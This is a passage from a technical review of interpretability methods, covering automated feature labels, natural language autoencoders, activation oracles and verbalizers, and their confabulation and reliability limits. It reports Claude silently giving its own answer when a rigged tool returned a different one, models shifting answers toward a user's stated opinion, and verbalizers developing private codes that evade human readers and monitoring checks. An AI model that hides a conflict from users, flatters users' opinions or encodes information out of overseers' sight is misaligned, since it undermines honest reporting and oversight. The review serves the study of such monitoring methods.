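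Testing features one at a time can still miss problems. *DECODE* (2026) warns that a feature can look consistent by itself even when absorption keeps it off in arbitrary cases. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that one accurate label may fit many features. If "legal language" accurately describes twenty features, a researcher can't use that label to distinguish them or decide which one to change.

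### What a feature does to the output

All of these labels describe what activates a unit. OpenAI's researchers pointed out that a neuron active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or might count sentences. Its inputs would be the same in either case.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a feature that is active mainly on text about business competition and makes words about war more likely. The two halves make sense together, since English has "trade wars" and "bidding wars", but either alone would be misleading. They tried two ways of labelling the output side. The cheaper one applies the logit lens to the feature's direction $v$, which gives the word scores $w$:

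$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to compute word scores. The other method amplifies the feature while the model processes random texts, then records which words' scores change most. In both cases, a language model then writes a label from the list of words.

Every label was tested in two ways. In the first test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if the first five produced a higher average activation. A label such as "the years 2000 and 2001" would easily pass this lenient test. In the second, a judge saw three sets of texts written by the model under study, one with the labelled feature amplified and two with other features amplified, and had to pick the set that the label described. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

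Labels from inputs did better on the first test and labels from outputs did better on the second, often by 15 to 30%. Combining the evidence usually beat any single method on both tests. The second test is better evidence about steering than about what the model normally does, because amplifying a feature well beyond its usual strength may have effects that the feature doesn't have in ordinary use.

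A label that covers both a feature's input and its output can describe a step in a computation. *From Input to Output* (2026) gives the example of a feature that activates on words about cats and promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely", and argues that neither "cats" nor "cuteness" is an adequate name. The paper introduces an AI agent that looks for evidence about both input and output before it writes a label. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, separates three claims that a label like "sentiment" can conflate. The feature may predict the sentiment of a text, it may change the sentiment of the model's writing when someone amplifies it, or the model may rely on it when judging sentiment. Each claim needs its own test, but Feldhus and Kopf found that, as of 2025, most automatic scores still measured only correlation.

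### When a rough label is good enough

A rough description of a neuron or feature can be useful if people know how often it is wrong. Doctors use imperfect tests on the same terms. But a description's error rate is informative only about inputs like the ones used to measure it.

Suppose that a feature labelled "threats" is active on 64% of threatening texts and 2% of others. If half of the texts are threats, 97% of the texts that activate it are threats. If only one text in a thousand is a threat, the feature is active on 64 threats and 1,998 harmless texts in every 100,000, so only 3% of the texts that activate it are threats, even though the feature and its label are the same. Bolukbasi and colleagues' results suggest that the 64% and the 2% may also change with the kind of text.

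Measuring the error also costs money. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) estimates that checking one label with three human raters and 180 inputs costs about $2.20, and that the estimated correlation would still be off by 20 to 25%. At that price, checking one label for every neuron in GPT-2 XL would cost about $676,000. Models can check labels more cheaply, but then someone has to measure the models' errors too.

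Rough labels are therefore most useful for searching. A researcher who wants to know how a model handles threats can use labels to pick fifty candidates out of a million features and then intervene on each. If one of the fifty labels is wrong, the researcher loses only the time spent testing that feature. Rough labels are much less useful for showing that something is absent. If the feature labelled "threats" is inactive, the text may still be threatening, since the feature misses 36% of threats. The model may also represent threats with features that have a different label or none.

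## Whether text that can rebuild an activation describes it

Researchers can check a feature's label against the feature's activity on new text. A paragraph about a whole activation is harder to check, because nobody has a list of everything the activation encodes. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, relies on reconstruction instead. If a second model can rebuild an activation from a paragraph alone, the paragraph must contain a lot of information about it. The paragraph's sentences could still be false, and several papers published since May have tried to measure how closely successful reconstruction corresponds to true descriptions.

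### From activation to text and back

Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer is a complete copy. Its prompt contains a special token and an instruction to describe a vector. The experimenters replace the token's usual starting vector with the activation, multiplied by a constant, and the verbalizer then generates four or five snippets of text. The reconstructor is a copy that ends at the layer the activation came from, which was two thirds of the way through the model for the main Claude NLAs. It processes the text inside a fixed prompt, and a learned matrix and offset convert its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

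Let $V$ stand for the verbalizer, $R$ for the reconstructor and $t$ for the text. With every activation $h$ scaled to length 1, training tries to minimise the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\|h - R(t)\|_2^2\right]$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. It estimates the activation from a text, and each training step adjusts its weights to bring the estimate closer to the real activation. This can't work for the verbalizer, because its output is a choice of words, and a word can't move a little in the right direction as a number can. The verbalizer learns by *reinforcement learning* instead. For open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a method called GRPO, in which the verbalizer writes several texts for the same activation and each text earns a reward:

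$$r(h,t) = -\|h - R(t)\|_2^2$$

Training then makes texts with above-average rewards more likely. If three texts lead to errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the verbalizer becomes more likely to write texts like the first and less likely to write texts like the third, whether or not either is true.

Nothing in the loss requires readable English. In some early runs, the text turned into gibberish while the reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, in which both halves train on summaries written by another Claude model. During reinforcement learning, a penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to the way it wrote after the warm start. In simplified form, the verbalizer's training maximises

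$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(h,t)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V(\cdot \mid h)\ \|\ V_0(\cdot \mid h)\big)$$

where $V_0$ is the verbalizer after the warm start, the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new verbalizer's probabilities for each next token have moved from the old one's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The usual measure of success is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), which compares the error with that of always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$:

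$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\|h - \bar{h}\|_2^2}$$

An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. The warm start typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain takes more steps than the one before. Raising the FVE of an NLA for Gemma-3-27B from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips.

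An FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that the text conveys 70% of what the activation encodes. Suppose an activation has only two parts, one that is +3 or −3 depending on the topic and another that is +0.3 or −0.3 depending on whether the model is about to answer "yes" or "no". If all combinations are equally common, the variance is $3^2 + 0.3^2 = 9.09$. A text that gives only the topic leaves an error of $0.3^2 = 0.09$, so

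$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{0.09}{9.09} \approx 0.99$$

The missing 1% contains the model's entire answer. FVE weights information by how much it changes the activation, which may have little to do with how much it affects the model's output or matters to an auditor.

### Hidden codes and invented details

A verbalizer and a reconstructor trained together could develop a private code, in which the exact wording or the order of the points carries information that a human reader would miss. To look for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Cutting the texts to two or three sentences lowered FVE much more, but that also removes ordinary information.

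These results are good evidence against a code that depends on particular English words or on the order of the points, but weaker evidence against a code that uses one ordinary meaning to stand for another. For example, if "mirror" had come to stand for a lamp, the French word for "mirror" could stand for a lamp too.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found codes of roughly this kind in all five standard runs of a small artificial experiment. The texts came from templates with blanks, such as a story with a particular object in it, so the true content of each blank was known. The verbalizer sometimes filled in a blank with a false word that the reconstructor needed to rebuild the activation. When Dingeto swapped in a reconstructor that hadn't trained with that verbalizer, the share of these coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true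 claims kept their effect. Nobody has shown that the Claude NLAs do this, but their texts have passed only tests that alter the text without changing its meaning.

The Claude NLAs invent details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller Claude model pick out the claims that an NLA made about the text Claude Opus 4.6 was reading, then check each one. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations. For a passage about Korean history, the NLA correctly mentioned historical records of the Joseon dynasty but also named a source, "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that wasn't in the passage. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

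Results from other models are less reassuring. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that false or unsupported claims became more common as FVE rose. They also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, and 76% to 93% of the claims in those NLAs' descriptions contradicted the source text or had no support in it. The standard is strict, because a sensible guess about what comes next counts as unsupported unless the text implies it. It also compares claims only with the text the model read, so a correct claim about what the model computed could still fail.

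False claims should make the reconstruction less accurate, so training might remove them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting one claim at a time. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text hurt more than deleting unrelated false ones. But both trends were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim.

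The two-part activation suggests why the pressure towards truth could be so weak. If the verbalizer's claims about the "yes" or "no" part are right only half the time, the best reconstructor ignores them, and the error is 0.09 whether a claim is true or false. If the claims are right 90% of the time, the best estimate is $0.3 \times (0.9 - 0.1) = 0.24$ in the direction claimed. A true claim then leaves an error of $0.06^2 \approx 0.004$, and a false one leaves $0.54^2 \approx 0.29$. So a false detail raises the error substantially only once the verbalizer usually gets details of that kind right, and until then getting them right lowers the error very little.

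### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

An NLA also offers a way to test whether its words correspond to something the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the text about rabbits that the NLA had written for the line break in Claude Opus 4.6's couplet, and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference to steer the model at the line break:

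$$\Delta = R(t_{\text{mouse}}) - R(t_{\text{rabbit}}), \qquad \tilde{h} = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

At strengths $\alpha$ of 0.5 and above, Claude stopped ending the second line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

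Replacing the whole activation with one reconstructed from the edited text didn't change Opus 4.6's behaviour. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the rhyme plan. So the replacement may have failed in Opus because of the choice of layer, although the reconstruction may also have been too inaccurate.

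The experiment shows that editing the text can produce a direction that predictably changes the model's output. It is weaker evidence that the original activation held a plan, because the edited text contained both "mouse" and "house", and the steering might just have made those two words more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this possibility and point to another experiment, in which editing a description of the rewards changed the model's answer without naming the answer.

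### Picking out an activation

In the heater network example, a reconstructor given only "between 10 and 20 °C" has to guess the exact estimate. If the text gives 17.3 °C and also mentions the rain or the "cool" band, the reconstructor can rebuild the activation perfectly by using the number and ignoring the rest. A perfect reconstruction therefore rules out omission, but not addition or imposed structure.

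Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, develop this into a general objection. They separate the part of a description that *identifies* an activation from the part that *characterises* what the activation does. Their example is a description with two claims: that a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The mention of apologetic words may be all the reconstructor needs. If someone replaced the second claim with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new wording moved the reconstructed vector.

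In the extreme case, the text is a copy of the original prompt, which can determine the activation exactly without describing what it encodes. The reconstructor contains the layers that produced the activation, so it could recover the activation by processing the same text again, if we ignore the fixed prompt around its input. For the activation at "Dallas", a verbalizer could get a perfect score by copying the prompt up to and including "Dallas", without mentioning Texas.

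Fraser-Taliente and colleagues anticipated this problem, which they call input inversion. Their NLAs sometimes quote the prompt, but they can't copy all of it, because a description has fewer than 500 tokens and the training activations come from longer contexts. The length limit is a good reason to think NLA texts contain more than copied prompts. But it doesn't change what the score measures, so a verbalizer could still score well by summarising the prompt.

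Šekrst and Geld's distinction is less sharp than it looks. "This state fires on apologetic words" is also a description that can be true or false, and many auditors mainly want to know what an activation encodes. Šekrst and Geld call a description faithful only if it correctly gives the state's role in producing the output. A text could fail this standard and still be accurate about what the activation encodes. Their argument therefore leaves open whether a good reconstruction is at least evidence that the text is right about what the activation encodes.

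They think the deletion results are also evidence that the score doesn't measure truth. If it did, they argue, deleting a false claim would have the same effect whether or not the claim was related to the text. That doesn't follow, because a description that names the wrong Korean chronicle still correctly conveys that the passage concerns Korean history, so even a good measure of accuracy could rank it above a claim about football. Their stronger point is that the deleted claims were all about the text the model had read, and none were about what the model was doing.

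An independent audit, Sood's *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*, has since tested a claim of that second kind. Sood gave two small open models questions after a user had stated an opinion, and the answer moved to the user's side in 47% of trials. Sood then added a sentence to each of 200 NLA descriptions, stating either that the opinion had moved the model or that it hadn't. The true sentence improved the reconstruction no more than the false one did. This may only be because the reconstructor is insensitive to sentences unlike those it was trained on. However, across the datasets in the audit, a linear probe on the same activations detected whether the answer had changed better than a simple classifier on the NLA descriptions did. The activations therefore held information about the change that was not easy to find in the text.

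### One false claim

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), which is still a draft, tests claims about content directly. It starts from a gap between how NLAs are trained and how people use them. Training compares each text with a single activation and doesn't test which of two accounts of that activation is true, which is what an auditor has to decide.

The experiment used activations from 40 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a released NLA for that model. For each activation $h$, Denamganaï took the NLA's own description as the true account and compared it with rivals. The reconstructor served as the judge, scoring each account $c$ by how closely its reconstruction pointed in the same direction as the activation:

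$$\text{score}(c) = \cos\big(R(c),\, h\big)$$

The true description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other conversations. For the harder test, another language model rewrote each description to make one claim false while keeping nearly everything else the same. One description made nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance, and the altered version only changed "trademark" to "copyright". Against these altered versions, the true description won 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The standard error was 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations, and the 95% interval, from 47.1% to 72.8%, includes 50%.

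The geometry explains why one false word makes so little difference. The reconstruction from the original text already misses the true activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves it by about 1.6 degrees, nearly at right angles to the existing error, so by Pythagoras, which is accurate enough for a rough estimate here, the new error is about

$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06^\circ$$

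The measured increase for rivals with one false claim was also 0.06 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true added 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much. Lightly rewording a true account therefore affected the judge's result more than making one claim false and leaving the wording nearly unchanged.

The false claims were somewhat detectable. Six mechanical ways of swapping a word, which didn't guarantee that the result was false, gave win rates of 48% to 51%. The 60.2% win rate is higher than any of these, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

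Denamganaï took the NLA's text as true, but in the audit by Lek and colleagues, 93% of the claims made by Anthropic's released NLA for the same model were contradicted or unsupported. If the original claim is wrong, replacing it with another wrong claim gives the judge no true account to find, which pushes the result towards 50%. The experiment may therefore underestimate how well reconstruction separates true claims from false ones. It also used a single released NLA and tested claims that a person could settle by reading the conversation, so claims about what the model intends remain untested.

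Dingeto reached a similar result by changing 1,517 specific claims in the descriptions of a released Qwen NLA. Only about 2% of the changes made a noticeable difference to the reconstruction. That figure is a lower bound because the test is insensitive. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, the test recovered that topic only 28% of the time. Probes suggested that most of the specific facts weren't in the activation. If so, the verbalizer added these details to a correct outline rather than misreading them.

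NLA texts also convey details beyond the outline. Lek and colleagues gave a language model pairs of descriptions whose sources were nearly alike, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked a question with opposite answers, such as who lent the book. They divided the probability the model gave the right answer when it read the matching description by the probability it gave that answer when it read the other one. The logarithm of this ratio averaged 0.6 to 1.1 after the warm start and 1.2 to 2.4 (ratios of about 3 to 11) after a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. So training for reconstruction makes the texts more informative about details, even while it fills them with unsupported claims.

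### Rewarding more than the average

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to requiring the reconstructor to give a single best estimate. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be any of four vectors, pointing right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). It points right, and the verbalizer writes "horizontal", which is true and rules out half of the possibilities. If the reconstructor then guesses "right", its squared error is 0 when the activation points right and 4 when it points left, for an average of 2. With no description, the same guess has errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2 across the four vectors, which also average 2, so writing "horizontal" does not reduce the average error.

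In general, if $\mu$ is the mean of all the activations that fit a description, the lowest average error the reconstructor can reach is

$$2 - 2\,\|\mu\|_2$$

Two descriptions therefore get the same reward if the activations they allow have means of the same length, however different those activations are. In the example, the mean is zero with or without the word "horizontal", so including the word doesn't change the reward.

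Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the text together with a noisy copy of the activation and trains it to remove the noise. The noisy copy is

$$x = a\,h + b\,\epsilon, \qquad a^2 + b^2 = 1$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $a$ and $b$ set how much of the activation survives. If the noisy copy lies halfway between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" settles which one it came from. The verbalizer earns a reward for text that helps at many noise levels, and in this example "horizontal" is worth about one bit, as one would expect of a word that halves the possibilities.

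Lek and colleagues trained both kinds of NLA on three open models. The classification column shows how often a language model correctly answered questions about the source text using only the description.

| Model | Method | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard NLA | 83.7% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard NLA | 77.8% | 84.2% |
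| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard NLA | 81.3% | 77.5% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA produced fewer unsupported claims on every model with almost no loss of accuracy, although most of its claims still lacked support. Language models made all the judgements. It is unclear why Flow-NLA reduced unsupported claims. The example with four vectors shows that a true and useful statement can leave the standard reward unchanged, but it doesn't show that the new reward penalizes false ones. Lek and colleagues accept that Flow-NLA may still reward unsupported wording. They also caution that other differences between the runs make it hard to attribute the improvement to the reward alone.

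### Changing the model

Dingeto leaves the NLA's reward as it is and changes the model under study. The method, *decodability supervision*, chooses certain content in advance and trains the model to keep it where a simple classifier can read it. During training, extra linear classifiers try to predict this content from the model's activations, and their error becomes part of the model's own loss:

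$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifiers}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{language}}$ is the usual loss for predicting text and $w$ is the weight given to the extra classifiers. In the artificial experiment with templates, new verbalizers trained on the altered model filled in the chosen blanks correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared.

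The results were more modest on Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. The chosen content included whether each of 64 words had appeared in the recent text. Only about 45% of the words that a new verbalizer mentioned had appeared there, compared with 6% for a model without the extra training. Checking the verbalizer with a new probe, independent of the training classifiers, worked much better. Given one true and one false claim, the probe scored the true one higher 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. When an adversary made a description false in whichever way least harmed the reconstruction, the edits removed about 87% of the usual penalty for a false word. The probe still ranked true words above false ones 95% of the time, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance.

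This gives an auditor a dependable check, but only on content that somebody chose before training. Free-text descriptions were supposed to remove that limitation. Applying the check to a finished model also requires training that model further. The check covers only what the activation encodes, and Dingeto found that altering the activation at the chosen point barely changed the model's behaviour, so the model may hardly use information that is easy to read from it. Making a model easier to describe is a reasonable goal, but achieving it wouldn't show that descriptions of the original model were accurate.

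### What a good reconstruction establishes

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the loss doesn't require the text to have any meaningful relation to the activation, and that the verbalizer could infer things the activation doesn't encode. They don't claim that a high FVE is enough to establish that a description is accurate. Their case for NLAs rests on the results of treating the descriptions as hypotheses and testing them in other ways.

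In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The NLA's texts mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the prompt's one obvious cue, the word "vodka". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, and later found some in the data. In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492, but Claude reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's texts suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before calling the tool. A separate method that traces the influence of SAE features supported this, and showed that the earlier answer had more influence than the tool's result.

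They also argue that an unprompted description is better evidence than an answer to a leading question. A verbalizer asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian can answer "yes" based on the question alone, while an NLA is given no question. This is a fair reply to the worry that auditors will find whatever they look for, but the verbalizer can still produce made-up details without being prompted.

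A high FVE shows that the description as a whole carries enough information, combined with what the reconstructor has learned, to estimate the activation far better than guessing the average. This limits how much the text can have left out, at least about whatever makes activations vary most. Readers other than the reconstructor can often understand the information too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions on five tasks where they knew something that the activations should encode, and scores rose with FVE, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%.

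FVE is very weak evidence for any single sentence in the description. Šekrst and Geld suggest extending the method of the rabbit edit to check sentences one at a time. A researcher would change one claim and run both versions of the text through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction didn't change, FVE would not support that claim. If it did, the researcher could steer the model along the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changed as the claim predicts.

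They expect such checks to take little work once the NLA has located a state, but a negative result would be hard to interpret. Replacing the activation had no effect on the rhyme in Opus 4.6, even though steering often changed it. An auditor who had tried only the replacement might have rejected the description of a rabbit, when the problem could have been the layer or the reconstructor.

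## Whether a description reports the model or the describer

A verbalizer is a language model, so it has already learned that Dallas is in Texas. If its description of the activation at "Dallas" mentions Texas, the network under study may have computed the state, as Gemma-3-4B-it did. But the verbalizer may also have recovered only the word "Dallas" and supplied "Texas" itself. The description would read the same in both cases, but in the second, "Texas" would be an addition if the network had not computed the state.

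In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these cases apart. They call information about a model *privileged* if people can get it by inspecting the model's internal states but not by outside means such as prompting. The wording of the prompt isn't privileged, because an auditor already has it, and neither is the location of Dallas, because almost any language model can supply it. An auditor hopes to learn from a verbalizer what this particular network did with the prompt.

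### How verbalizers take in an activation

Patchscopes needs no training. Researchers insert a single activation, and the result depends on the layer where they insert it. They therefore usually try every layer and count the result as correct if any output contains the right answer, which allows 32 attempts for a model with 32 layers.

The trained LatentQA verbalizer receives a question and one layer's activations for all the tokens in a text. *Activation oracles* develop this idea. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes an oracle as a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Researchers insert one activation at each of a row of placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, and the oracle answers a question about those activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on a wide mix of tasks and reported that they generalized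 to situations unlike their training and matched or beat the best existing methods on auditing tests.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention in their review of earlier methods that training oracles to reconstruct the text around an activation makes them better at answering other questions. This training also lets oracles take a shortcut called *text inversion*, in which they recover the text the model was reading and answer from that. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) calls this the usual objection to any method that reads activations in natural language, citing Jakkli and colleagues (2026). *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) agrees that text inversion makes oracles hard to evaluate, and also lists hallucination and vagueness as problems. It found that four changes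 to the training improved the oracles' capabilities only marginally.

### Answering from the text alone

Earlier researchers had tested verbalizers on snippets of text that mention, for example, a country, a product or an athlete. The verbalizer receives activations from the snippet and has to name the country's currency, the company that makes the product or the athlete's sport. Li and colleagues repeated six of these tasks and added a baseline, in which the same model receives the snippet and the question but no activations. They counted an answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first 20 tokens.

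They also tested text inversion directly by training a copy of Llama-3.1-8B to recover a text from its activations at layer 15, then having an ordinary model answer the questions from the recovered text. Given the activations of every token, the copy recovered the text nearly word for word. With only a single activation, it usually kept the structure of the text but lost the details. For example, it recovered "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

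These are the average scores over the six tasks, with the activations of every token for the recovered text:

| What produces the answer | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| A model that reads the original text | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| A model that reads text recovered from activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| A LatentQA verbalizer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Where the scores match, recovering the text would be enough to produce the LatentQA verbalizer's score, so we can't use these tasks to determine whether it works that way. But the verbalizer beat the text baseline on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and positions (0.66 against 0.59). Some of that gap may come from the scoring, because a model that reads ordinary text tends to give long answers, which can run past the 20-token limit.

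The Patchscopes figure is also less reliable than it looks. When Li and colleagues ran the same evaluation one job at a time, rather than in parallel on separate processors, the average for Llama rose from 0.38 to 0.49, still well below the score for simply reading the text.

### Recovering the text first

Text inversion is less of a problem when researchers can read the recovered text. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces AVPO, which splits a verbalizer's work between two models. An *inverter* receives an activation but no question, and writes its best guess at the source text. A separate model then answers questions using only this recovered text. If an answer is wrong, a researcher can check whether the error was already in the recovered text.

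The inverter first learns to reproduce source texts of up to 64 tokens from the activation at the last token. Ordinary training of this kind treats every token as equally important, so "the" counts as much as a name. In the next stage, the inverter writes eight versions of each text, and training favours versions with a high reward over versions with a low one:

$$R = \lambda_g G + \lambda_d D + \lambda_a A$$

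$G$ scores how well another model can answer a question about the text's gist, $D$ scores how well it can answer one about a detail, $A$ measures how many names and numbers match the original, and the $\lambda$s are weights that add up to 1.

On combined gist and detail questions about activations from Llama-3.1-8B, activation oracles scored 0.42, LatentQA 0.48, and the best earlier method 0.49. AVPO scored 0.46 after the first stage and 0.61 after four rounds of the second stage. A much smaller inverter, Qwen3-4B, scored 0.62. Zhao and colleagues report that AVPO made up patients' names far less often than the other trained verbalizers when it described activations from clinical summaries.

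Part of the gain may be specific to the scoring, since Qwen3-32B both provided the rewards during training and judged the final answers. The later versions also repeated themselves a lot. After four rounds, in 28% of the Llama inverter's outputs, at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats. An inverter is still a language model, so it can fill a gap in the text with a plausible date or name.

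For privileged information, AVPO has a more basic limit, because its best possible output is a copy of the prompt. Given a copy of the Dallas question, the answering model would supply "Texas" itself, although a researcher could at least see that the recovered text didn't contain the word.

### People who don't exist

Li and colleagues tested whether verbalizers can report what a model has learned by teaching the target model facts that the verbalizer hadn't learned. They invented 72 people, gave each a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game, and generated 500 biographies and interviews about each. They fine-tuned the target model on these texts, fed it "My name is" followed by one of the names, and asked a verbalizer that hadn't been trained on the texts about the resulting activations.

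The PersonaQA dataset has three versions. In the original, the facts fit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. PersonaQA-Shuffled assigns the same facts to names at random, so Aziz is French and skis. In PersonaQA-Fantasy, both the names and the facts are made up. Thexyx Wyryx, for instance, lives in Lumina, plays Prismcourt and eats Braiseroast.

The LatentQA verbalizer named the right country for 72% of the people in the original dataset, while a model given only the text did so for 36%. On the shuffled dataset, the verbalizer's accuracy fell to 3%. When Li and colleagues compared the same kind of answers with the original countries, which the target model had not learned, 94% matched. On PersonaQA-Fantasy, LatentQA and Patchscopes both scored zero on all six questions.

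The 94% appears to come from the verbalizer inferring answers from the name without using what the target learned. But the target was also a Llama model, and it presumably associated the name Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan before fine-tuning. Its activations may still encode that association, in which case the verbalizer reported something real about the target but missed what fine-tuning had added.

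The zeros on PersonaQA-Fantasy are also ambiguous, because the verbalizers may have omitted the facts or the activations may not have contained them. The target had learned the facts, since it could complete sentences such as "Thexyx Wyryx is from" with 50% to 92% accuracy, depending on the attribute. But a model can store a fact in its weights without retrieving it whenever the name appears. "My name is Thexyx Wyryx" doesn't require the model to retrieve a favourite drink, and the activations came from the first half of the network.

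### How much guessing would explain

Li and colleagues ran another test with 200 fantasy people and about ten possible answers to each question. This time, they also fine-tuned the verbalizer on some of the people. To check whether the target's activations contained the facts, they trained a linear probe on the activations for 160 people and tested it on the other 40.

| Who had learned about the fantasy people | LatentQA, average | Patchscopes, range | Linear probe, average |
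|---|---|---|---|
| Target and verbalizer | 24% | 18–47% | 25% |
| Verbalizer only | 27% | 24–50% | not tested |

The verbalizer performed equally well whether or not the target model had information about the people. Li and colleagues conclude that verbalizers draw on their own knowledge and may need training on the same data as the model they describe.

These scores need to be compared with chance. With ten equally common answers, one guess is right 10% of the time, and the chance that at least one of $k$ independent guesses is right is

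$$1 - 0.9^k$$

If each independent guess has a 10% chance of being right, the chance of at least one correct guess is 19% with two guesses, 47% with six and 97% with 32. Patchscopes gets 32 attempts, but they are far from independent because neighbouring layers tend to give similar outputs. All of its scores in the table match what two to seven independent guesses would get, so they are not evidence that it read anything from the activations. Li and colleagues checked this on PersonaQA-Shuffled by prompting a model 32 times without any activations. That model scored 19% on both favourite sports and favourite games, while Patchscopes scored 24% and 27%.

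LatentQA gives one answer, so its averages of 24% and 27% are well above the 10% expected from guessing, though guessing would score higher if some answers were more common. When only the verbalizer had learned the facts, its best score was 45%, on favourite foods. This is the clearest sign in the study of a verbalizer adding its own knowledge, because the target had not learned those facts. On countries it scored only 12%, close to guessing.

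The probe's results make the other half of the comparison hard to interpret. The probe scored 18% on countries, or 7 of the 40 people. Random guessing would average 4, and would get 7 or more about one time in ten. The target could recall only 20% of the countries, so there was little for any method to find. The probe scored higher on foods, at 38%, but overall it did no better than the verbalizers. If the activations hardly encoded these facts, the experiment can't show how well a verbalizer reports facts that the activations do encode.

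The study gives good evidence that verbalizers sometimes add information of their own, and weaker evidence that they can't report information that only the target model contains. All the models had about 8 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues leave open whether larger ones would do better.

A verbalizer can also get its answer from the question. Li and colleagues took activations from a text about a New Zealand coin and asked the LatentQA verbalizer about the official currency, adding that it "must be" the shekel. The output was "The official currency is indeed the Shekel." When the question suggested the Hungarian forint more tentatively, the verbalizer gave the correct answer, the New Zealand dollar. Even harmless changes of wording lowered the verbalizer's accuracy by 4 percentage points on average.

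### Habits from the warm start

The verbalizer in an NLA receives no question, but it is first trained on another model's summaries. For this warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each one up to the cut. They then trained the verbalizer to produce each summary from the activation at the last token. Claude had the text but not the activation, so the verbalizer began by learning what Claude would write about a text. At the end of training, it still wrote in Claude's format of short paragraphs with bold headings.

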